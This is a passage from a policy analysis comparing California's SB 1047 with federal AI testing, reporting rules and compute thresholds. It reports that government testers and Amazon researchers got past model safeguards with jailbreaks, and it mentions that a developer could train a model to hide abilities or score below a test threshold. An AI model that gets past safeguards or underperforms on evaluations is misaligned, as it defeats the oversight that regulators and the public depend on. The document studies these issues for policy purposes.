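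Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 of the newer frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and found a median score of about 18%. They concluded that the commitments were often too vague for anyone to determine whether a company had kept them. SB 1047 addressed this problem by requiring objective, detailed protocols, though companies would still have had reason to promise as little as the law allowed.

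A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise. In February 2026 Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure of the model's safety. An executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". SB 1047 would not have preserved this pledge, because its ban covered use and release but not training. But it would have applied the same release ban to every developer of a covered model, including Anthropic's competitors.

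## Voluntary federal testing and California's mandatory duties

BIS would have learned about frontier models only from developers' written reports. The AI Safety Institute, also in the Commerce Department, could test models itself but could not require companies to provide them. SB 1047 would have required every covered developer to test its models, whether or not it wanted federal help, but would not have given any government the models to examine.

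### The August 2024 agreements

The institute announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024, the day the California Senate gave SB 1047 final approval. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) mentioned the California vote as part of the regulatory pressure on the companies.

Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that set up a framework for the institute to get access to the company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Both sides would study how to measure models' abilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. The institute also planned to work with the UK AI Safety Institute to suggest safety improvements.

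*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding. NIST's announcement mentions no duty to delay a release or to act on the institute's advice. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the memoranda did not provide for public transparency about the tests. They also did not cover frontier developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic.

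NIST presented the agreements as building on Executive Order 14110, but they relied on the companies' consent rather than the Defense Production Act, so they were able to outlast the order.

### The first published tests

In November 2024 the American and British institutes published their joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared it with its predecessor and two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o, in biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development. They also tried to break its safeguards.

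In many of the tests the model worked as an agent, meaning that it used software tools to complete a task in several steps. The testers gave it a description of the task and the tools. The model proposed a command, the testers' software ran the command in an isolated environment and returned the result, and the cycle repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives these scores:

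| Tester | Task | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Solve 40 public cybersecurity challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| UK | Solve "apprentice"-level cybersecurity challenges | 36% | 29% |
| US | Improve other AI models (100% is the most that humans achieved) | 57% | 48% |
| UK | Complete software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% |
| UK | Complete general reasoning tasks | 47% | 35% |

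On the 40 public cybersecurity challenges, the upgraded Sonnet solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14. With so few challenges, the margin of error on each score is about seven percentage points, so the test could not show which model was better at hacking.

In biology, the US institute used part of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Sonnet scored well below human experts in every category except reading data tables. With software tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings.

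The results on safeguards were the most worrying. The US testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, and most of them worked. The UK testers also used jailbreaks of their own and routinely got past the safeguards. Both institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness.

The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October, and published them on 19 November. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to take the results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". Testing had covered a few subjects in a limited period, and users with more time would probably find better ways to use the model and to defeat its safeguards. The testers had also spent much less on running the model than it would cost to pay a person to do the same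 tasks, so the scores may understate what it could do.

US AISI and UK AISI published a similar test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. They examined its abilities in cybersecurity, biology, and software and AI development, but this time did not list safeguards as a separate subject. NIST reported that the institutes again had limited time and again shared their findings with the company before release.

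The models in these tests were much weaker than today's. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than "all but the most skilled human security experts". With a model that capable, a warning four weeks after release could come too late.

### Later agreements under CAISI

On 5 May 2026, the institute, by then renamed CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, officials had also renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

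Under these agreements, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Testers can then measure what a model can do when it does not refuse requests, which is roughly what someone who stole its weights could get it to do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings and let experts from other agencies take part.

Days after the announcement, CAISI's staff were told to take the page down, without explanation, according to a source in Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). The White House and the Commerce Department would not comment on the record about whether the programme was continuing.

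### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary framework for developers and a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models".

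A developer can ask the government whether an unreleased model meets that standard. If the model does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together, and early access lets the partners strengthen their defences. Because the partners' access follows the 30 days, officials could see a model well over a month before the public does.

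The order's section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, explains that participating developers keep control over when they release a model. The order also leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, which mattered ten days later.

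The scheme is narrower than Biden's order, concentrating on cyber abilities. It also gave CAISI a smaller role than the centre might have expected. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reported that several security agencies, including the NSA, were given responsibility for testing. Officials then told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the new order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On 30 June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter asking the White House to let the centre publish its research where possible.

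The administration finished the framework in August and kept it secret. On 4 August officials went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Only participating companies would get the details (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026), and nobody outside knew which partners would qualify or whether any foreign government could. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). On 10 September the framework was still unpublished (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

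There may be good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to hide an ability or score below the threshold. The reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a process they knew little about.

### A lab declines testing

Under both the 2024 agreements and Executive Order 14409, a developer can refuse to let federal testers see a powerful new model without breaking any rule. Officials can ask again or try to persuade the developer. The Congressional Research Service lists this among the order's possible gaps, along with a narrow definition of covered models and a review that may be too short to find the risks.

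The gap exists in practice. NIST's announcements of August 2024 and May 2026 name five companies but not Meta, although Meta attended the August 2026 meeting. A company that has signed an agreement can also still withhold a particular model.

SB 1047 would not have forced a developer that refused federal testing to accept it, but the developer would still have had to assess its model and hire an outside auditor. The refusal might also have counted against it in court. Reasonable care under the bill would have depended partly on how a developer compared with similar ones, so the state could have pointed out that competitors let government experts test their models.

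A developer may test its own model badly. Federal testers are more independent, and the NSA knows things about cyberattacks that a company does not. The two schemes complement each other because the bill would have guaranteed that somebody tested the model, and the federal scheme offered a better tester to developers who wanted one.

### A test finds a dangerous ability

Suppose instead that a developer volunteers, and NSA testers find that its unreleased model can break into the control systems of a power grid without expert help. Under the federal scheme, officials could tell the developer about the finding, help it choose utilities for early access and use the order's new clearinghouse to coordinate repairs to the vulnerable software. SB 1047 provided no way to warn the utilities or repair their systems.

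The developer would then decide whether to add safeguards, delay the release or do neither. Anthropic released Sonnet in 2024 after learning that testers could get past its safeguards. That decision was defensible because rival models had the same weakness and Sonnet's abilities were modest, but the agreement would still have left the decision to Anthropic if those abilities had been alarming.

SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases would have applied, and a developer that knew of the NSA's finding could hardly have argued that the danger was unforeseeable.

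However, California might never have learned of the finding. The NSA's benchmarking process is classified, and a company probably could not lawfully pass a classified result to a state attorney general. The state would have had to rely on the developer's own tests and on employees willing to report what they knew. State officials could learn of test results more easily in 2024, when the institutes published them. Even then, given the testers' warning about how to read the Sonnet report, California could not have used it to prove the model unsafe, nor could Anthropic have used it to prove the model safe.

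### A lab releases anyway

Neither the agreements nor Executive Order 14409 would give officials the power to stop the developer from releasing the grid-hacking model. Officials would need a different law, and the Commerce Department identified such a law in June 2026.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, was for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both off for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

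The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor breach, since every other model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it still trained a new safety filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. According to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reported by DW, it did so after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included proactively detecting and addressing security risks.

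Anthropic had worked with the government on testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release, but this did not protect it from the directive to suspend access. The episode is still the best evidence of what Washington can do once a model is out. Commerce acted within three days, far faster than most lawsuits, and the letter Anthropic received gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

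Export controls are also poorly suited to recalling a model. They restrict foreigners' access, so a developer that could verify nationality could have kept selling a model to Americans, even if the model could help them attack an American power grid. The controls worked as a recall in June largely because Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign.

SB 1047 targeted the harm directly. California's attorney general could have asked a court to stop the release of the grid-hacking model, regardless of who its users were, and sought a penalty for any damage. The state would have had to persuade a judge with evidence, which the company could have contested. If Anthropic's account of the facts is right, California would probably have lost a case about Fable, and the attorney general might well have declined to bring one, because a flaw that weaker models could also exploit is poor evidence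 of an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

### Consent and compulsion

The strongest argument for voluntary testing is that it encourages companies to be candid. A company that lets officials probe a model without safeguards for weeks is exposing its weaknesses, and it has more reason to do so if those officials cannot fine it. Anthropic says that government testers helped it find and fix weaknesses by trying several versions of its jailbreak filters before release, on models such as Claude Opus 4, and it treats their feedback as a regular part of its work on safeguards. If every flaw they found could be used as evidence in a state lawsuit, Anthropic's lawyers might have advised it to show them less.

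SB 1047 would have reduced this effect but not removed it. A court would have considered how rigorously a developer had investigated risks, so a company that avoided looking for them would have weakened its own defence. Companies would still have had a reason to be careful about what they wrote down, and the bill's requirement of full test records would have strengthened that reason.

Voluntary testing is also faster. The first joint test appeared less than three months after the agreements, while SB 1047 would not have required state guidance until 2027. Officials and companies can also change an agreement as models change. The federal scheme can draw on classified knowledge and on technical staff that a state would struggle to match. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that collecting so much sensitive material makes federal systems that hold details of unreleased models a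 target for thieves.

The voluntary scheme is flexible for the government as well as for the companies. Since 2024 officials have renegotiated the agreements, taken down an announcement, paused public reports and moved much of the testing to agencies that work in secret, all without a vote in Congress. A California statute would have stayed in force until the legislature changed it or a court struck it down. The voluntary scheme did outlast Biden's order, whose revocation ended mandatory reporting to BIS, so voluntary arrangements are not always more fragile than mandatory ones. It survived because the companies and the new administration both still wanted it, but the administration could revise its terms.

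It is also unclear how voluntary the scheme now is. Weeks after the action against Anthropic, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users, Semafor reported. OpenAI worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was making a "de facto licensing regime". That overstates the order, which says it must not be read as creating a licence, but other companies have a strong reason to volunteer after seeing Anthropic lose its newest product overnight.

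Anthropic concluded that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It later asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. That request partly serves its interests, since equal rules would also bind its competitors, but it is also consistent with Anthropic's experience. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related argument that the country should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". SB 1047 would have provided some of what both wanted, through published protocols, outside audits and a court to hear disputes. It would not have provided federal testers, and a developer could have met all of the bill's duties without giving them access to its model.

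## Which models each government covered

A developer could have had the same duty under both the order and the bill only if both governments covered its model. Both texts used a threshold of 10^26 operations, so most of the largest models would have fallen under both. They differed on low-cost models, biological models, models that one company builds from another's, and small models with dangerous abilities.

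### The federal definition

The order defined a dual-use foundation model partly by what it could do. BIS repeated the definition in its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register. The model had to learn from broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw material such as text, without people labelling it). It had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and work across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. BIS listed three examples:

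- making it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation

Safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition. A model that could explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous would have counted even if its developer had trained it to refuse to do so.

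Nobody can confidently apply this definition before a model is trained, because its abilities do not exist yet. The order therefore directed the Commerce Department to set technical conditions and supplied interim ones. The interim conditions covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted primarily of biological sequences, the strings of letters that represent DNA or proteins. Biological models are usually far smaller than chatbots, so most would have fallen below the main threshold.

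Under the proposed rule, a company would first have had to notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations, however narrow or harmless the model. The model's potential danger mattered only afterwards, because BIS's follow-up questions concerned dual-use foundation models. A company training an enormous video generator would have had to send the notice, but might then have been able to reply that its model did not meet that definition. BIS left biological models out of the rule and planned a separate survey for them.

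BIS also specified how to count operations. Much of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying two numbers and adding a third, which a chip can do in one step. BIS counted this as two operations. SB 1047 did not specify a count, so a developer could have counted it as one and reported about half as many operations to California as to the federal government for the same training run.

### California's definition

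Until 2027, SB 1047 defined a covered model as one whose training used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. The developer had to calculate that cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, regardless of what it actually paid. The definition did not consider how dangerous the model was, how broad its training data was, or how many parameters it had.

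A model could also qualify through fine-tuning, the adjustment of a trained model's weights with additional data. If a company fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, the result was a new covered model and the company took on all the duties of its developer. Otherwise the result was at most a "covered model derivative", and the original developer still had to take reasonable care that such derivatives did not cause critical harm. The fine-tuning threshold therefore determined which company was responsible for a modified model, which mattered most to companies that let anyone download their weights.

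Under SB 1047, a copy of a covered model fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this meant that a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a covered model nor a derivative, though cheap fine-tuning can be enough to remove safeguards. This gap looks like a drafting mistake, since the bill elsewhere required developers to guard against unsafe modifications, and a court might have interpreted the definition to include such copies.

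The bill was also unclear about training in stages. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations, released the model, and trained it further with 4 × 10^25 a few months later, the total would exceed 10^26. But the second stage would not count as fine-tuning a covered model, because the first stage had not produced one. Coverage would have depended on whether a court treated the two stages as one training run.

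### Working the cost test

Whether a training run meets the dollar test depends on how much useful work each chip does and what an hour of its time costs. A reasonable assumption is 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40% of the theoretical maximum of Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip in 2024, because chips spend some time waiting for data. At that rate a chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour the run costs about $139 million, which is above California's $100 million threshold. The total falls below the threshold if the hourly price is less than about $1.44.

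The $2 price is a round figure, since rents vary by supplier, contract length and year. The table shows how much the answer changes with the price.

| Useful operations per second | Chip-hours for 10^26 | Cost at $1 an hour | Cost at $2 | Cost at $3 | Price at which the cost is $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^14 | 139 million | $139 million | $278 million | $417 million | $0.72 |
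| 4 × 10^14 | 69 million | $69 million | $139 million | $208 million | $1.44 |
| 8 × 10^14 | 35 million | $35 million | $69 million | $104 million | $2.88 |

A faster chip usually rents for more, but if it does twice the work for less than twice the rent, the cost of 10^26 operations falls, and models drop out of California's definition while staying in the federal one. At $2 an hour for the fastest chip in the table, $100 million buys 1.44 × 10^26 operations, which would have become California's effective threshold. That threshold would have kept rising without a vote as computing got cheaper.

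The dollar test was presumably meant to protect smaller companies and universities that might one day be able to afford 10^26 operations. That is a reasonable aim, but a model that cost $80 million to train is no safer than the same model trained for $120 million a year earlier. Unlike the federal trigger, the test also depended on prices, which gave a developer near the threshold some room to choose. On the middle row of the table, an assumed market price of $1.40 gives a cost of $97 million, and $1.50 gives $104 million. The bill required only that the developer assess the cost "reasonably", and either price might have met that standard.

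### Four test models

The table applies SB 1047 and the executive order to four invented models, again assuming 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The rent is $2 an hour except for the cheap general model, whose developer trains it when the market price is $1.

| Model | Training | Cost | SB 1047 | Order and proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological model | 10^24 operations, mostly on DNA and protein sequences | $1.4 million | Outside | Covered, through the separate survey |
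| Cheap general model | 1.2 × 10^26 operations | $83 million | Outside | Covered |
| Fine-tuned model | 4 × 10^25 operations on top of another company's covered model | $56 million | Covered | Unclear |
| Small model that is very good at hacking | 10^25 operations | $14 million | Outside | Fits the definition, but no report due |

The biological model is ten times over the federal threshold for its type but a hundred times under California's, because SB 1047 set no separate threshold for biological models. The bill would not have required the developer to test it, even though weapons that cause mass casualties came first in its list of critical harms.

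Federal coverage of the fine-tuned model was unclear. The order's interim conditions applied to any *model* trained with more than 10^26 operations, and this model's total exceeded that. The proposed rule applied to any training *run* above 10^26 and counted fine-tuning as training, but the second company's own run used only 4 × 10^25. That company could reasonably have concluded that it had nothing to report. California's bill more clearly required the company to write a protocol and assess the model like any other developer.

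A small model capable of hacking is the hardest case for both governments. If it has tens of billions of parameters and broad training, it meets every part of the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Its developer would still have had nothing to file, because BIS used compute to decide who reports. Newsom gave a similar reason for objecting to size thresholds when he vetoed SB 1047. The bill's whistleblower protection extended to dangerous models of any size, but it bound only developers of covered models and their contractors, so an employee of a company that built only small models could not have relied on it.

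A company can obey two rules with different boundaries, so none of these mismatches is a conflict. Nor does a developer face duplicate duties for a model that only one government covers. However, a developer near either boundary had to classify its model twice, once under each rule.

### How the thresholds would have changed

Commerce planned to update its technical conditions "as necessary and appropriate" but had no timetable. It could have changed them within months of an alarming discovery or left them unchanged for years.

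SB 1047 would have required California's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the compute thresholds for initial training and fine-tuning by 1 January 2027, and every year after that. The agency would have had to consider how much compute had been used to train covered models that were reasonably likely to cause or enable critical harm, the thresholds that federal law and guidance used for similar risks, and the views of companies, academics and open-source developers. If it missed the deadline, the original thresholds would have stayed in force.

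The duty to consider federal thresholds could have kept California's compute threshold close to the federal one, though it did not oblige California to copy it. The agency could change the bill's compute figures but not its dollar figures, which rose only with inflation. It could therefore have matched a federal increase of any size, but at the assumed speed and rent, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so lowering the threshold below that would have had no effect. If Commerce had learned that models like the small hacking model were dangerous and had cut its threshold to 10^25, California could have adopted the same number, but a model costing $14 million would still have been outside the bill.

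### Drift in the networking threshold

The order and the bill also covered owners of large computing clusters, which both defined partly by how fast the machines could exchange data. The order set the threshold at more than 100 gigabits a second, and the bill used the same figure. On 11 September 2024, two weeks after the legislature's final vote and before Newsom had decided on the bill, BIS proposed raising the federal threshold to 300.

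A cluster with 200-gigabit links and enough computing power would have met California's definition but not the federal one. California's agency could have updated only the definition of a covered model, so the legislature would have had to amend the statute to close the gap. BIS also specified that owners should measure a cluster's speed "without sparsity", excluding the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros in the data. Manufacturers sometimes advertise the higher figure, and the bill had no rule on which one to use.

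The change in networking speed would probably have mattered little. Nvidia's A100, the chip most associated with 200-gigabit links, performs about 3 × 10^14 operations a second, so a cluster would have needed around 320,000 of them to reach the 10^20 operations a second that both definitions used. Newer chips generally come with faster links. But the definitions diverged within two weeks on a detail that nobody disputed, and California could have matched the federal one only by passing another law.

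### Models above 10^26 today

When BIS proposed its rule, few if any models in use exceeded the 10^26 threshold, but outside estimates from 2025 put xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 above it. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google probably exceed it too. There is no official list. Developers seldom publish their training compute, and SB 53 does not require them to. Federal reporting would have given a count to officials but not to the public.

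Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* gives the best available forecast of the total. It projected ten notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, a doubling about every eleven months. Epoch AI concluded that regulators will have to either oversee a large number of qualifying models or keep raising the threshold. The same problem arises sooner under the European Union's AI Act, which uses 10^25 to identify models that pose "systemic risks".

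The 10^26 threshold apparently excluded every model that existed in 2023. But a model from early 2025 that exceeds it will still exceed it after newer models have overtaken that model, so a law that keeps the threshold at 10^26 covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier.

### SB 53, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank. All three laws use a threshold of 10^26 computing operations for training a model. Law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that Illinois's figure matches the one in Executive Order 14110. That order introduced the threshold and has since been revoked.

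SB 53 dropped the cost test and defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). A foundation model must have broad training data, general-purpose output and a wide range of uses. This brings California's definition closer to the federal one, though it still has no test of danger. The operation count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification, which settles how to count training done in stages.

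A developer of a frontier model now counts as a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue is easier to check than the market price of computing at the start of a training run, and the test does not weaken as chips get cheaper. However, a new company could raise billions from investors and train a model using far more than 10^26 operations, yet avoid the heavier duties because it had almost no revenue.

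The cheap general model from the table would therefore be a frontier model under SB 53, while the biological model and the small hacking model would not. The fine-tuned model probably qualifies, but the company that fine-tuned it probably does not count as a frontier developer, because that status depends on how much compute the company itself used.

SB 53 also changed the updating procedure. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and recommend changes to the legislature, but it cannot make changes itself. Its recommendations must align with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as SB 53's purposes allow, whereas SB 1047 only required the agency to take federal thresholds into account. The department must also favour definitions that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify, two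 criteria on which SB 1047's cost test would have done badly.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began much closer to SB 1047. As first signed, it covered models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered models made from them by knowledge distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's output) if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The distillation rule would have covered some small models with dangerous skills, including the hacking model in the table if its developer had distilled it from a covered model.

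New York dropped that when it amended the Act. The final version follows California on which models it covers, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains, and uses the same $500 million revenue test. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), limits the law to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

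Illinois uses the same compute and revenue figures as California and New York, and also counts later modifications towards the compute total. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though many of its duties start in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). As long as the three states keep the same figures, a developer can classify a model once for all of them, which was never possible with SB 1047 and the federal order.

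### Executive Order 14409

Trump's June 2026 order classes models by their cyber abilities and has no compute threshold. The cut-off and the testing process are classified, and officials share the cut-off with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

Under the voluntary framework that followed in August, a model is covered only if it is also closed-source, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, according to people briefed on the framework who spoke to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). This excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The White House had still not published it in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists the choice of models as unresolved.

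Directly measuring a model's abilities addresses the main complaint about compute thresholds. If the small hacking model is closed-source and good enough to count as state-of-the-art, officials could cover it whether its training took 10^25 operations or any other amount. But they would learn of it only if its developer came forward, and Axios reported that many companies with less advanced systems would probably be left out. The biological model is harder to place because the order measures only cyber abilities, while the framework's "national security risks" could extend to biology.

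Excluding open models is difficult to defend on safety grounds, because a developer cannot withdraw weights that other people have already copied, so only review before release could help. SB 1047 applied the same thresholds to open and closed models, and developers could calculate for themselves whether a model was covered. Under the 2026 order, a developer has to ask the government to find out whether its model is covered.

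## Customer checks for large computing clusters

Federal reporting and SB 1047's duties both depended on developers coming forward, so a developer that told neither government about a training run might have escaped notice. But many developers rent the chips they train on, and the provider knows who its customers are and roughly how much computing power they use, even if it never sees the model. Officials would also have had few companies to ask, since BIS judged that four large providers dominated the market.

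The federal government and California both proposed rules for companies that rent out computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security published its proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on 29 January 2024. Nine days later, Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered these companies in section 22604.

### Why the federal checks stopped at foreigners

The federal rule began as a response to foreign hackers who rented servers from US cloud companies, attacked American targets and moved to new servers before investigators could trace them. On 19 January 2021, the day before leaving office, Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

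Section 4.2(c) of Biden's 2023 order told Commerce to propose a rule requiring cloud providers to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Section 4.2(d) extended the identity checks to foreign resellers, which buy American cloud capacity and sell it on.

Instead of the Defense Production Act, these provisions relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president who has declared a national emergency regulate dealings with foreigners. In the letter to Congress printed with the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden tied them to an emergency over foreign cyberattacks that dates from 2015. The emergency powers act gave Commerce no general power to investigate American customers. California had no such limit, and section 22604 applied to customers of any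 nationality.

### Almost the same list

Section 4.2(d) listed the records that foreign resellers would have to keep about their foreign customers. Section 22604 required cluster operators to collect nearly the same information:

- the customer's identity
- the means and source of payment, including card and account numbers or a cryptocurrency wallet
- the email address and telephone details used to verify the customer's identity
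- the internet addresses from which the customer used or administered the account, with the date and time of each access

The bill's wording is so close to the order's, down to the phrase "virtual currency wallet or wallet address identifier", that its drafters probably copied it. The order also required a street address, while the bill required a business purpose. The federal proposal went further by covering the customer's "beneficial owners", meaning individuals who own at least 25% of the customer or exercise substantial control over it.

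The state and federal rules would have required nearly the same information about a large foreign customer, so a cloud company could have met both requirements with one slightly longer form. The rules differed in most other respects.

| Subject | SB 1047, section 22604 | Proposed federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who must check | Operators of clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second | All US providers of rented computing, including US resellers, and their foreign resellers |
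| Which customers | Any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model | Foreign customers of any size, including those on free trials |
| How long to keep records | Seven years | Two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it |
| What officials receive | Records, if the attorney general asks | A report on each large foreign training run, and a yearly certification of the provider's checks |
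| Power to cut off a customer | Operator must be able to shut down the customer's resources promptly | Commerce may ban or restrict accounts |
| Civil penalty | Up to $50,000, then $100,000, with a $10 million cap on related violations | Up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
| Criminal penalty | None | Up to $1 million, and up to 20 years in prison for individuals, if wilful |

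The shutdown duty has no close federal equivalent. The bill would have required operators to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train or run models, but it did not specify when they had to do so. An operator could therefore have met the duty and still refused to shut down a customer's resources until a court ordered it. Section 22604 also did not require operators to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, although the bill required this of developers.

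Commerce's power to ban accounts would have worked more slowly. The proposed text gave providers 180 days to act on a ban, although BIS's explanation of the rule put it at 30 days. Either period could have been too long to stop a training run.

### When a customer would have triggered the checks

The smallest cluster covered by section 22604 could perform 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It would need 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at full theoretical speed, or about 33 days at a more realistic 35% of that speed.

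Section 22604 would have applied to any customer that used enough computing power to train a covered model, whether or not the customer was training anything. It set no time limit and covered customers that rented only part of a cluster. At 35% efficiency, a customer renting a tenth of the machines would reach 10^26 operations in about 331 days. A company that rented the machines to forecast the weather could also have used that much computing power, in which case the operator would have had to collect its details and ask about its plans.

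The bill's cost test made the trigger harder to apply. At $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 chips cost $4.8 million a day and reach $100 million in about 21 days. A perfectly efficient customer would pass 10^26 operations on day 12 but would not have spent enough to train a covered model until day 21. At 35% efficiency, the customer would not pass 10^26 operations until day 33, after spending about $159 million. An operator cannot easily know in advance how efficiently a customer will use the chips, so the practical approach would have been to check everyone who signed a contract for tens of millions of dollars of computing.

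The federal identity checks applied to foreign customers of every size, so they did not require this arithmetic. The training reports did depend on a technical threshold, which BIS left to a later rule. Until Commerce set one, the order's interim test covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster in a single data centre with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. A foreign firm that split its training between two sites might have fallen outside that test.

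A provider had to report such a deal when it had "knowledge" of it. BIS defined knowledge to include awareness that a deal was highly probable. Officials could infer that awareness if a provider wilfully avoided the facts, so a provider could not have escaped the duty by declining to ask why a customer wanted 100,000 chips.

### Three customers

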